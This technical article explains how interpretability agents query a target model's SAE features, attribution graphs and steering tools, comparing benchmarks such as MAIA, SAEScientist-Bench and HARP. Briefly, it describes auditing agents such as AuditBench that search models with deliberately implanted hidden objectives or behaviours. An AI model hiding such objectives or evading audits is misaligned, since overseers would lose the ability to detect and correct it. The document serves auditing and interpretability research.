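# How language-model agents query a model's features, attribution graphs and interventions through tools

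## What an interpretability agent is and what it can call

Interpretability research tries to determine what a neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Researchers did much of the early work by hand, examining individual neurons in image classifiers and text models and reporting what each one responded to, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Current models are too large to study this way. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who use an agent to explain features (the units in which researchers now describe a network's internal state), say a single layer yields hundreds of thousands of them.

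Researchers have begun to use language models to do interpretability work. In the simplest arrangement, which several studies use as a one-shot baseline, a model receives fixed experimental results and explains them in a single response. An investigator agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It calls tools to request experiments on another model (the target model), reads the results and eventually reports its findings. It learns about the target's internals only through those calls, so their design could plausibly affect what the agent finds, what the search costs and how long it goes on.

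### MAIA and its successors

In 2023, Schwettmann and colleagues proposed an Automated Interpretability Agent, a language model that experimented on black-box systems but could work only with text. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to images in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* and added a small programming interface. Their agent, MAIA, ran on the vision-language model GPT-4V and wrote short Python programs using two classes, `System` and `Tools`. `System` wraps the network under study. The agent passes it a list of images and gets back, for each one, how strongly a chosen neuron fires and a masked copy of the image that highlights the region responsible. `Tools` has calls that fetch the 15 images from a standard dataset on which the neuron fires most strongly, generate or edit images from a text prompt, and log results. To limit confirmation bias,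 it also has a call that asks a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which has not seen the earlier experiments, to describe the images.

If a neuron seems to respond to bow ties, the agent can request the same photograph with a plain shirt in place of the bow tie, run both versions through the network and compare the neuron's activations.

The researchers scored each description by how well it predicted which new images would make the neuron fire. MAIA did better than MILAN, an earlier system that labels a fixed set of images in one pass, and often matched human experts who used the same programming interface. For artificial neurons with known behaviour, human judges preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of pairs and to the expert's in 53%. These results don't show how the choice of interface affects an agent's descriptions.

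The tool ablation in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* keeps the agent, MAIA, the same and changes which tools it can call. Average accuracy was lower when MAIA had only the top dataset images or only generated images than when it had the full set of tools. Replacing the image generator, Stable Diffusion, with the stronger DALL-E 3 raised accuracy. Rott Shaham and colleagues concluded that the quality of the tools limited the agent more than its ability to use them. However, DALL-E 3 also generated the test images, so some of the gain may come from the match between tool and test. The conclusion also does not fully hold for later agents, some of which receive good evidence and fail to act on it. MAIA still needed human steering because it drew conclusions from small samples and its image editor sometimes removed the wrong object.

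MAIA's interface has outlasted its backbone model. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses a looser version of the design. MAIA had to write each experiment inside one prescribed function, but the newer agent writes free-form blocks of code, reuses variables from earlier experiments and displays results in any layout. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA-style agent to label visual concepts, with a shortened prompt for smaller models.

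Other groups used agents to study language models. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 post from Anthropic, introduced agents that search a model for concerning behaviour. One of them won an auditing game, in which the auditor must uncover an objective that researchers deliberately trained into the target model. According to the post, interpretability tools and a search over the training data were key to the win. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents*, a 2026 conference paper, couples two loops, one that tests competing explanations of a feature and one that finds features worth explaining.

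### The loop

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) describes a typical agent loop. The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, explains what one component of a language model contributes to a known task, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A component is either an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, or an MLP, which processes each position separately.

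The agent starts with some results already in its prompt, which the researchers computed in advance on ten examples. In each round it

1. reads the results of the previous round,
2. writes down three to five hypotheses that could explain them,
3. names the tools it wants to call next, with their arguments and a reason for each experiment.

A separate program then runs the experiments and returns the outputs, and the next round begins. The run ends when the agent states a final hypothesis without requesting another call. The agent's report contains a short description of the component and a summary of the main evidence. On average, the agent made 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds per component.

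Loops differ mainly in what the agent keeps between rounds and in what ends the run. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that look for hidden behaviours the researchers implanted in 56 language models. According to their accompanying blog post, the agent keeps a research log and a running list of candidate behaviours. A program keeps prompting the agent to continue until it has written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then asks it for ten predictions, so the agent does not choose when to stop.

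### What the calls read and change

When a language model processes a text, it computes a vector of numbers for every token at every layer. These vectors are its activations. A single neuron, one number in such a vector, often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit of explanation. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the whole vector in other terms. It approximates an activation *x* as a constant plus a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

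x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training pushes nearly all the weights f to zero on any one token, so a handful of entries account for the activation. Each entry is a feature with direction dᵢ, and fᵢ measures how strongly it fires. Many features track a recognisable concept, and people or language models label them, usually after reading the texts on which they fire most strongly (the top activations). These labels are hypotheses and can be wrong.

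An SAE describes the network's state at one point, whereas a transcoder imitates a step of the computation by predicting an MLP's output from its input, also using a few active features. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda that proposes an agent to choose among such methods, describes transcoders as sparse, interpretable replacements for the dense layers. Using transcoders in place of MLPs lets researchers estimate how much one feature contributes to a later one. An attribution graph collects these estimates for a single prompt. Its nodes are features, input tokens and possible outputs, and its edges estimate the direct influence of one node on another.

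Reading alone cannot establish that a feature affects the output, so the agent also needs to intervene. Steering adds a direction to the target model's activations while it runs, to see how its output changes. Ablation removes the contribution of a feature or component, for instance by setting it to zero, and measures the effect. Activation patching runs the target on one prompt but replaces one component's output with its value from a second prompt. If the prompts differ only in a name and the patch switches the answer to the one for the second prompt, that component carries information about the name.

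A tool schema is the description of a tool that the agent receives, which includes the tool's name, what it does, and the arguments it accepts and their types. The agent calls the tool by writing text in a format that matches the schema. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for offering tools in this way. A developer sets up a server once, and any compatible agent can call its tools. Schemas, calls and replies all take up room in the context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once. *AnyBottle*'s shortened prompt, for example, is for models with a window of about 32,000 tokens.

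### The same affordance in different tools

An affordance is something the agent could do to the target model, such as reading its SAE features. A tool provides an affordance as a named call with fixed arguments and a fixed reply format. A method that works well for a researcher can still be provided in a form the agent cannot use. Sheshadri and colleagues write that "turning affordances into useful tools requires significant iteration".

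The agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built can make a call that tests a hypothesis about an SAE feature on text the agent writes itself. One feature in their study seemed at first to respond to the word "video". If so, it should have fired on sentences about music videos. The agent generated such sentences, and the results pointed to a narrower pattern, video as recorded evidence.

Sheshadri and colleagues offer the same capability as a fixed report. Their tool, `get_fixed_prompt_sae_features`, takes no arguments. The researchers ran each target model on 50 prompts they chose and took the 50 strongest features at every token. A second language model then removed features that concerned only syntax, as well as any position where the features shared no theme. The agent receives the remaining list. It can find leads in this list, but it cannot check whether a feature fires on a new sentence,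 so it has to follow up by chatting with the target.

An agent with a programmable notebook decides for itself how to package results. The interpretability company Goodfire has published an open package that gives agents a Jupyter notebook over MCP, and its *You and Your Research Agent* calls the notebook the most important tool the company has found for agents that run experiments. In a notebook, the agent can load an SAE and compute a raw array of feature activations, with a row for each token and a column for each feature. The SAE that Parkhamchuk and Payne used has about 16,000 features, so a passage of 100 tokens produces about 1.6 million numbers, almost all zero. The agent can run any query on this array, provided it writes the code and prints only the part it needs.

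All three forms draw on the same underlying quantity, but if a study tests only one of them, its finding that "SAE features" help or do not help may not hold for the other two.

### What the designer of an interface decides

Packaging an affordance comes down to a fairly short list of decisions. The table gives each with an example from the agents above.

| Decision | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
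| Arguments | What the agent may specify in a call | The patching tool of Haklay and colleagues accepts prompt pairs that the agent writes |
| Size of the reply | How much text or data comes back | Sheshadri and colleagues cap a steered answer at 100 tokens |
| Form of the reply | Numbers, prose, images or a mixture | MAIA's neuron call returns an activation value and a masked image |
| Labels or raw values | Whether the agent sees what a feature supposedly means, or only how it behaves | The fixed SAE report uses ready-made descriptions of the features |
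| Batching | How many experiments one call runs | Some tools in *AuditBench* run 20 or 100 test inputs per call |
| Built-in controls | Which comparison the tool makes without a request | The steering tool in *AuditBench* returns a normal answer beside the steered one |
| Budget | How much the agent may spend | 25,000 tokens of the agent's own writing in *AuditBench* |
| Stopping rule | Who ends the run, and on what grounds | *AnyBottle* prompts its agent to conclude after 25 rounds |

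Several of these decisions move work from the agent to the tool. The batch tools in *AuditBench* are scaffolded tools, meaning they do part of the agent's job. A second model writes the test inputs, and the agent supplies at most a hint. Similarly, a tool with a built-in control returns an unsteered answer alongside the steered one, because the agent might not think to ask for it.

Any such decision can affect accuracy, cost, or when the agent stops. Accuracy is the hardest to compare across studies because each measures something different. MAIA's descriptions had to predict neuron activations. In *AuditBench*, a run succeeds if any of ten predictions names the implanted behaviour. Haklay and colleagues had a judge model match the agent's explanations to ones published by human researchers. Percentages from these studies are therefore not comparable, and only comparisons within a study,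 with the same agent and task, can isolate the interface's effect.

Researchers may measure an agent's resource use in money, tokens or calls. Parkhamchuk and Payne paid between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. Even at the lower figure, 100,000 features would cost $39,000. The budget in *AuditBench* doesn't count the text that tools return, so very long replies use none of it, though they still fill the context window.

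An agent can stop before it has tested its best hypothesis, or continue for too long. In several of Parkhamchuk and Payne's runs, the agent reached a correct explanation partway through, kept refining it, and finished with a worse one.

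## Looking up features and the texts that activate them

An agent first has to find the features relevant to its question. A feature dictionary for a single layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google, can have 131,072 entries, and their numbers don't indicate what they respond to. Entry 41424, for example, responds to Portuguese. Tools therefore let an agent search with whatever it already has, such as a feature number, a word or a passage of text.

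### The lookup calls

| Call | What the agent supplies | What comes back | What the call can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number | Model, dictionary and index | The stored record of one feature | Any feature whose number the agent doesn't know |
| By label | A word or phrase | Features whose labels have a similar meaning | Features with a wrong, vague or missing label |
| By text | A passage | The features that fire most strongly on it | Weak but selective features below the cut-off |
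| Top activations | A feature | The stored texts on which it fires most strongly | Everything the feature does at lower strength |
| Lower activation levels | A feature and a range of strengths | A sample of texts from that range | Rare, very strong activations |
| Promoted tokens | A feature | Output tokens that the feature directly makes more or less likely | Effects that pass through later layers |

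Neuronpedia, a free platform that hosts features and other data from inside language models, supports most of these calls. It identifies a feature by model, dictionary and index. In an example from Neuronpedia, `gemma-2-2b/3-gemmascope-att-16k/4232` is entry 4232 in a dictionary of about 16,000 features for the attention output at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. The index identifies a feature only within that dictionary, so an agent that gives the right index but the wrong layer can get a well-formed record of an unrelated feature.

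When an agent searches by label, Neuronpedia compares its phrase with the labels of about 50 million features and other vectors, so the results depend on how accurate the labels are. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) tests this with ten concepts whose names are themselves the labels of SAE features. It measures how well each feature separates texts about its concept from other texts, using the AUROC, which is the chance that a random text about the concept scores above a random text that is not about it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The features averaged 0.704, and 0.693 when the other texts were on closely related subjects. Features whose labels exactly matched the concept were therefore only moderately good at detecting it.

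Searching by text avoids the labels. The agent supplies a passage, a server runs it through the target model and the SAE, and the reply ranks the features that fired. Neuronpedia's *Inference Server* has a call that returns the top features at every token. However, some features fire on a large share of all text, and they can fill the top places whatever the passage is about. One correction, which *Retrieval is Enough* uses for its SAE baseline, multiplies each activation cᵢ by a penalty for common features:

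scoreᵢ = cᵢ · log(1/fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the proportion of tokens on which the feature normally fires. With natural logarithms, the activation is multiplied by 0.69 for a feature that fires on half of all tokens and by 9.2 for one that fires on one token in 10,000.

The tool can find a feature's promoted tokens without using any text. It compares the feature's direction with the vector the model uses for each possible output token, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest values. This can help when a feature has no example texts. One feature page on Neuronpedia shows no known activations but lists "Gateway", "API", "Client" and "Documentation" among the promoted tokens, which gives a hint about the feature. Promoted tokens also help with features that prepare the next word, because these may fire on texts that have little in common except what comes next, and a reader who looks only at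 the texts may miss the pattern. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes an automatic labelling method that takes promoted tokens into account and is better at recognising these features.

Once the agent has a promising feature, it can query the same server for other features in the dictionary with a similar direction. This is useful because a dictionary may split a concept across several features.

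### Why top activations mislead

The top twenty texts for a feature show what activates it most strongly, but they are little help in understanding the much larger number of texts that activate it weakly.

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the feature that best matches a named concept. Each concept had a reference feature and a set of hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the concept but are not examples of it. For instance, an English sentence about Portuguese grammar is a hard negative for the Portuguese language. The reference features fired at some strength on 61% of the hard negatives, but almost always fired more strongly on real examples, so the hard negatives could be missing from a list of top activations. An agent can set a threshold to ignore weak activations when detecting the concept, but ablating the feature may also change how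 the model handles the hard negatives that activate it.

A strong activation can also have little to do with the concept. In the search for a feature about cats, Claude Opus 5 found that feature 19127 fired at 32.92 on a sentence about a cat on a windowsill. No other feature in the dictionary fired more strongly, and the reference feature came third at 30.96. Opus 5 then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". Feature 19127 fired at 44.00 and 24.54 on them, while the reference feature barely fired or did not fire. Opus 5 rejected 19127 because it seemed to detect the letters "cat", and Tan and colleagues give the same explanation.

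That explanation is probably wrong too. In the search for a Portuguese feature, which used the same layer of the same model, Kimi K3 measured feature 19127 at 35.33 on an English passage about a food market and at 39.75 on its Spanish translation. Neither passage contains the letters "cat". If both searches used the same dictionary, as the benchmark's design implies, the feature fires on many kinds of text. Opus 5 was right to reject the feature, but all its informative tests contained "cat". A few unrelated texts, or a sample from the middle of the feature's activation range, would probably have shown that the feature also fires on text without "cat". Agents that write their own test sentences, like the one Parkhamchuk and Payne built, can look for such cases, but only if they include texts unrelated to their hypothesis.

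### Relying on a hosted service

An agent can call Neuronpedia without loading the target model. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes free tools and APIs that require no set-up or GPU. They cover steering and attribution graphs as well as the lookups above. In June 2025, Lin announced a collaboration with Anthropic that lets users generate graphs on request.

Hosts limit requests because running a model costs them money. Neuronpedia allows 240 steering requests an hour, according to its *Steering* documentation, and only on models for which it runs inference. Each request returns both the normal and the steered output, so an agent that tries each feature on 20 prompts could test 12 features an hour. That is enough to compare a shortlist but too few to screen a whole dictionary of features. In 2025 Lin announced higher limits for approved users.

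Neuronpedia speeds up repeated text searches and steering calls by returning saved results instead of running the model again. The agent's test texts can therefore end up in someone else's database, which matters if they come from a confidential audit.

Hosted services can also disappear. Goodfire released a desktop interface for Llama-3-8B that let people search and steer the model's SAE features. In a February 2026 notice at the top of *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, Goodfire announced that it had deprecated its "SAE demo interface and API". Goodfire had promoted a broader service, Ember, which could suggest features and steering strengths from a short prompt and train classifiers on feature activations. The notice doesn't name Ember but probably covers it. An agent that relied on the deprecated API would need new tools, and researchers could no longer repeat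 its experiments exactly.

Neuronpedia users have some protection against this. The platform is open source, and people can host their own copy with their own models and data. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* offers complete downloads for some SAEs. A downloaded copy preserves labels and stored activations, but the agent still needs a machine that can run the target model to test new texts.

### SAEScientist-Bench: one lookup call, ten agents

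Tan and colleagues gave every agent the same tool, so their results compare agents rather than interfaces. The results also show how far capable agents get with a good lookup call and no way to intervene.

In each of the benchmark's 20 tasks, the agent receives a description of a concept and has to submit one of the 131,072 features in an SAE for layer 9 or layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The tasks cover 17 concepts, three of which appear at both layers. Six tasks concern languages, and others concern documents such as job postings and tax forms, or subjects such as gardening and archaeological excavation.

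The agent can examine the target model only by calling `probe_sae`, which accepts up to 64 texts that the agent has written. The call can either retrieve the features that activate most strongly on each text or measure candidate features that the agent names. In both cases, it returns activations and each feature's rank in the full dictionary. The agent can make any number of calls within the time limit of 60 minutes per task.

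An evaluator then scores the submitted feature on texts and prompts the agent has not seen. There are three scores:

Rank = 100 × 2r_ref / (r_f + r_ref)

Activation = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

Steering = 100 × max(0, (T_f − max(T_base, T_random)) / 4)

In the first formula, r_f is the submitted feature's average rank among all features on texts about the concept, and r_ref is the same for the reference feature. A feature as prominent as the reference scores 100, and a more prominent one can score up to 200. The activation score measures how cleanly the feature separates texts about the concept from hard negatives and unrelated texts. For the steering score, the evaluator steers the model with the feature while the model answers 20 ordinary instructions. GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appears in the answers. From the average rating, T_f, the formula subtracts the rating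 without steering or the rating with a random steering direction, whichever is higher. The overall score is the mean of the three scores.

| Agent | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering | Retrieval calls | Candidate-test calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference features | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | | |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
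| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.57 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.57 | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 | 7.2 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.34 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.27 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
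| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

The scores are averages over three runs of all 20 tasks, and the calls are averages per investigation. The top three agents are too close to rank, since Kimi K3's overall score varied by about 1.9 points between runs and Sonnet 5's by 2.2. Sol and Luna ran in Codex, while the other agents ran in Cursor, so the results in each row reflect both the model and the agent program.

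The best agent scores within about six points of the reference features on selectivity, but on steering the best agent reaches only slightly more than half the reference score.

### The Portuguese task

To find a Portuguese feature, GPT-5.6 Sol first asked for the top 80 features on each of eight Portuguese passages. It found the feature it eventually submitted, 49607, only after widening the search to the top 500. It then compared the candidates on texts that differed in language, topic and format. The results for 49607 and for the reference feature, whose identity Sol did not know, were as follows.

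| Test text | Reference feature (41424) | Sol's choice (49607) |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese passage about Sunday mornings | 20.96 | 7.04 |
| Portuguese request for a restaurant table | 26.81 | 6.62 |
| English passage about the Portuguese language | 33.67 | 0.00 |
| Spanish translation of the Sunday passage | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Galician translation of the Sunday passage | 8.62 | 4.19 |
| List of Portuguese words | 23.08 | 5.04 |

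On this evidence Sol's choice was reasonable. The reference feature fired harder on English text about Portuguese than on Portuguese itself, and Sol's feature did not fire on the English text at all. Both features achieved perfect selectivity on the evaluator's texts, and Sol's steered slightly better, with 88.75 against 85.00. But it was much less prominent. On the evaluator's Portuguese sentences, it had an average rank of about 643 in the dictionary, compared with 13 for the reference feature. Its rank score was therefore

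100 × 2 × 13 / (642.6 + 13) ≈ 3.97

which reduced its overall score to 64.24. The reference feature scored 95.00.

A prominent feature is easier to find and accounts for more of the model's activation. But Sol's feature works at least as well for detection or steering, and the overall score does not reflect that.

Kimi K3 submitted the reference feature and received the full 95.00. Its English control text was about Portugal as a holiday destination, and the feature happened not to fire on it. If Kimi K3 had written about the Portuguese language instead, as Sol did, the feature would have fired strongly and Kimi K3 might have rejected it. Claude Opus 5 misread its results. It chose a feature that fired at 3.81 on a Portuguese passage and 4.50 on the English translation. The feature had no steering effect, and the overall score was 13.9.

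The scores also depend on how the evaluator turns many token activations into one number for a text. The simplest method is to take the maximum. One control text is an English sentence that lists the words "Lisboa, fado, obrigado, pastel". Sol's feature fired on one token in it, at 5.56. On a Portuguese sentence about keeping a copy of a document, it fired on three tokens with a peak of 2.96. The English sentence therefore gets the higher score for Portuguese if the evaluator takes the maximum.

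Tan and colleagues instead average the feature's three highest token activations. The English sentence's score drops to 5.56 / 3 ≈ 1.85, since its other tokens contribute nothing, and the Portuguese sentence scores 2.60. Over all the Portuguese evaluation texts, this raises the AUROC of Sol's feature from 0.969 to 1.000 and its activation score from about 94 to 100. The AUROC of the feature that Claude Opus 4.8 chose rises from 0.927 to 0.958.

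Averaging a feature's activation over all the tokens in a text works well for a feature that detects a language, because most words in the text show which language it is. It works less well for a concept that appears in a single token. In a three-token text, a feature that correctly fires on only one token gets an average two-thirds lower than its activation on that token. A lookup tool that returns one number per text should therefore state how it calculates that number or let the agent choose the method.

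### Does the steering gap come from the agents or the tool?

Tan and colleagues conclude that agents are good at finding selective features but worse at identifying those with a causal effect. Part of this gap may come from the tool, because `probe_sae` only reads activations. An agent with two equally selective candidates could not steer with each and compare the answers.

The repeated runs allow a rough estimate of how much a steering call could add. Each agent submitted one feature per task in each of three runs. Keeping only the feature that steered best on each task raises Grok 4.6's score from 31.47 to 46.00, closing more than half the gap to the reference features, and Kimi K3's from 30.26 to 38.09. These figures are optimistic for a choice among the three submissions because they use the final scores to pick the best one. But an agent with a steering call could compare more than three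 candidates.

There is also evidence that the tool is not to blame. Tan and colleagues took some reference features from Neuronpedia's steering presets, which would favour the references, but the only preset they name is for cats, and every agent had the same steering score on that task. For the other concepts, the selection procedure they describe uses activations on positive and negative texts, much as the agents did. If the curators looked at nothing else, features that steer well can be found without running steering tests. However, the curators checked the reference features on the same texts that the evaluator later used, so the reference selectivity of 98.92 is a generous standard. In the Portuguese task, the reference feature's weakest real example scored 14.4 and its strongest control 13.0, so one more control like Sol's English passage would have made the two groups overlap.

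The evaluator also used a fixed steering strength for the reference features in each task, but chose the strength for other features by testing. It tried several strengths on five prompts, discarded those that produced broken text where possible, and kept the one that best evoked the concept. This difference could help or hurt the agents' features. The references are also not an upper limit. On real estate listings, a feature that agents chose in seven of nine runs raised the concept's presence by 90% of the scale, against 39% for the reference. Settling the question would require running the same agents with and without a steering call, which Tan and colleagues did not do.

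Tan and colleagues also conclude that rigorous hypothesis testing determines success, but agents that made more candidate-test calls did not consistently score higher. Across the ten agents, the rank correlation between the number of these calls and overall score is about 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order. Gemini 3.8 Flash made 13.5 calls per investigation and came sixth, while Kimi K3 made 3.2 and came first. With only ten agents, this comparison could miss a moderate correlation. Tan and colleagues argue that the quality of the tests matters more than their number, but they support this with individual cases and do not measure quality across the 600 investigations.

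Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 had almost the same overall score. Opus 5 followed a more careful procedure but submitted the reference feature about as often, in 25 of 60 investigations compared with 24 for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 tested the reference feature and then chose another in 27 investigations, while Sonnet 5 did so in nine. Sonnet 5 more often saw the reference feature in a list and never tested it.

These counts also show that agents rarely failed because their searches missed the reference feature. It came up in at least 57 of Opus 5's 60 investigations, and Opus 5 passed over it in more than half of them. Some of those decisions may have been as defensible as Sol's, but others were errors in reading the results. GLM-5.2, for example, submitted a feature for clinical symptoms even though it had fired at 70.25 on a patient history without any symptoms, a result GLM-5.2 dismissed as negligible.

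### Searching stored activations instead of a dictionary

All the lookups so far require a trained dictionary. *Retrieval is Enough* avoids this requirement with HARP, a method that gives an agent a searchable store of the target model's activations, each with the text it came from.

To build the store, a program runs about 3,900 documents from The Pile, a public text collection, through the target model. At one layer, it saves the activation for every token with 64 characters of text on either side, producing about 26 million entries. The program subtracts the average activation from each saved activation, and every search ignores the ten directions along which activations vary most. Otherwise the nearest matches would tend to reflect what most activations have in common.

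The agent, which runs on GPT-4o mini, receives an activation without the text behind it and has to work out which concepts it contains. It

1. searches for about ten stored activations close to the one under study and reads their texts,
2. identifies a theme that several of the texts share,
3. calculates a direction for that theme by averaging the activations that fit it and subtracting the average of some that do not,
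4. removes that direction from the original activation and searches again.

If the theme disappears from the new results, the agent accepts the concept and looks for the next one. Otherwise, it can choose better examples or remove several related directions at once. However, its instructions require the agent to produce a fixed number of concepts and to accept its best attempt if the check keeps failing, so the final list can include concepts that did not pass.

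A second set of tools lets the agent build a detector for a concept it has already chosen. The agent writes 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept, such as "The doctor said she would call back" and the same sentence with "he". The tools return the activations for these sentences, calculate the average difference between the two sides of each pair, and measure how far a new activation points in that direction.

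*Retrieval is Enough* compares HARP with an SAE and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept, all texts (AUROC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| Detecting a concept, hard negatives only (AUROC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Steering towards a concept (0 to 2) | 0.20 | | 0.02 |
| Naming a secret word the target model hints at | 73% | 80% | 51% |
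| Inferring the user gender the target model assumes | 94% | 91% | 72% |

*Retrieval is Enough* claims in its abstract that HARP outperforms both alternatives on all its tasks, including secret elicitation. But in the paper's results, the oracle scores seven points higher than HARP on the secret words. The paper reports no error bars.

The abstract's description of the SAE baseline as "SAE-based agents" is also misleading. For secret words and gender, a fixed program ranks the features that fire on the activation and gives their labels to GPT-5 nano, which makes a guess but cannot test a feature, write a sentence or search again. For concept detection and steering, the baseline uses the single feature whose label matches the concept. The comparison therefore cannot show whether HARP's lead comes from its store of texts, the agent's freedom to experiment, or the weakness of labels. The steering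 score does not necessarily mean that the dictionary lacks useful directions. Some features in SAEScientist-Bench, which uses the same target model, steer well, but people or agents chose them by their activations.

The secret-word task comes closest to comparing the two kinds of reply, passages and labels. HARP makes just one call, reads ten retrieved passages and names their common theme, so it cannot experiment, and neither can the model that reads feature labels. HARP gets 73% and the label-reading model gets 51%, which suggests that raw text can be more useful than labels. But the two methods use different language models and take the activation from slightly different tokens, so the gap can't be attributed to the interface alone.

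*Retrieval is Enough* describes HARP as substantially cheaper than the alternatives but gives no dollar figures. HARP saves on training because it needs only a pass over the documents and some disk space. It can also add new documents without retraining, which helped on a task about legislative bills. Each question takes more computation than a single pass through an SAE or an oracle, because an agent has to make several calls. Reusing the detector is especially inefficient, since the agent writes its 25 sentence pairs again every time, and the instructions warn against running it over a whole dataset. Avoiding training matters less for a model like Gemma 2, which already has free SAEs, and most for a new or newly fine-tuned model for which nobody has trained a dictionary.

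## Giving an agent an attribution graph

An agent can learn from a feature lookup that a Texas feature fired on a prompt about Dallas, but not whether that feature helped produce the answer "Austin". An attribution graph can estimate this for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that the main open library now implements.

### Building the graph

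The method starts by replacing the target model's MLPs with transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the model's state at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A feature in a per-layer transcoder contributes only to the MLP output of its own layer.

On test prompts for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model with the largest cross-layer transcoder predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. To match the original on the prompt being studied, the method adds error nodes that supply whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. It also holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. Each feature's input is then a linear function of the nodes before it, so their contributions add up exactly to that input.

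The finished graph includes these error nodes alongside the features, input tokens and possible outputs. A feature that fires at two positions in the text gets two nodes. The weight of the edge from a source s to a target t is

edge(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s → t) is the change in the target's input for each unit of that activation. One backward pass from a target gives all the edges into it. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so an agent that follows a path back to one can go no further.

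The method holds attention fixed, so the graph shows the information that attention moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has very little influence in the graph, and they suspect it matters mainly by changing where the model attends. An agent that relied on the graph alone could wrongly conclude that the word hardly matters. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026), Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced a type of graph with attention nodes, which also lists the features that caused the model to attend from one position to another. Neuronpedia can generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

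### Influence and pruning

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Direct edges to the output don't reliably show which features matter, because a feature may affect the output through several others. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add up each node's influence over all paths.

They first take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target:

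A_ts = |edge(s → t)| / Σ_u |edge(u → t)|

A_ts is the share of t's input that comes from s. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The matrix A² holds the totals for all two-step paths, A³ for all three-step paths, and so on, so the total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The right-hand side lets a program sum over every path at once.

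Suppose the output "Austin" receives an edge of +3 from feature F and −1 from feature G. Their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. F gets 80% of its input from the token "Dallas" and 20% from an error node, while G gets all its input from "Dallas". The token's total influence on the output is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.85, and the error node's is 0.15.

G makes "Austin" less likely, but its influence is still a positive 0.25 because the calculation ignores signs. A tool that reports influence should therefore return the signed edges as well.

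The 0.85 is also the graph's replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens. A second score, completeness, gives partial credit by measuring how much of each important node's input comes from nodes other than errors. In one pair of graphs for the same prompt, completeness was similar, 0.80 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.78 with per-layer ones, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. An agent that traces paths in the per-layer graph will much more often reach an error node, where the path stops.

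Pruning keeps the most influential nodes, just enough to account for a chosen share of the total influence on the output, about 80% by default. It then prunes the remaining edges the same way, with a default of about 98%. Ameisen and colleagues report that this typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. They also show graphs for one acronym prompt pruned at different node thresholds.

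| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The same threshold can produce graphs of very different sizes. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a threshold of 0.7 on another model, with per-layer transcoders, and got graphs of about 585 features. A tool that returns a whole pruned graph should therefore let the agent limit the number of nodes as well as set a threshold.

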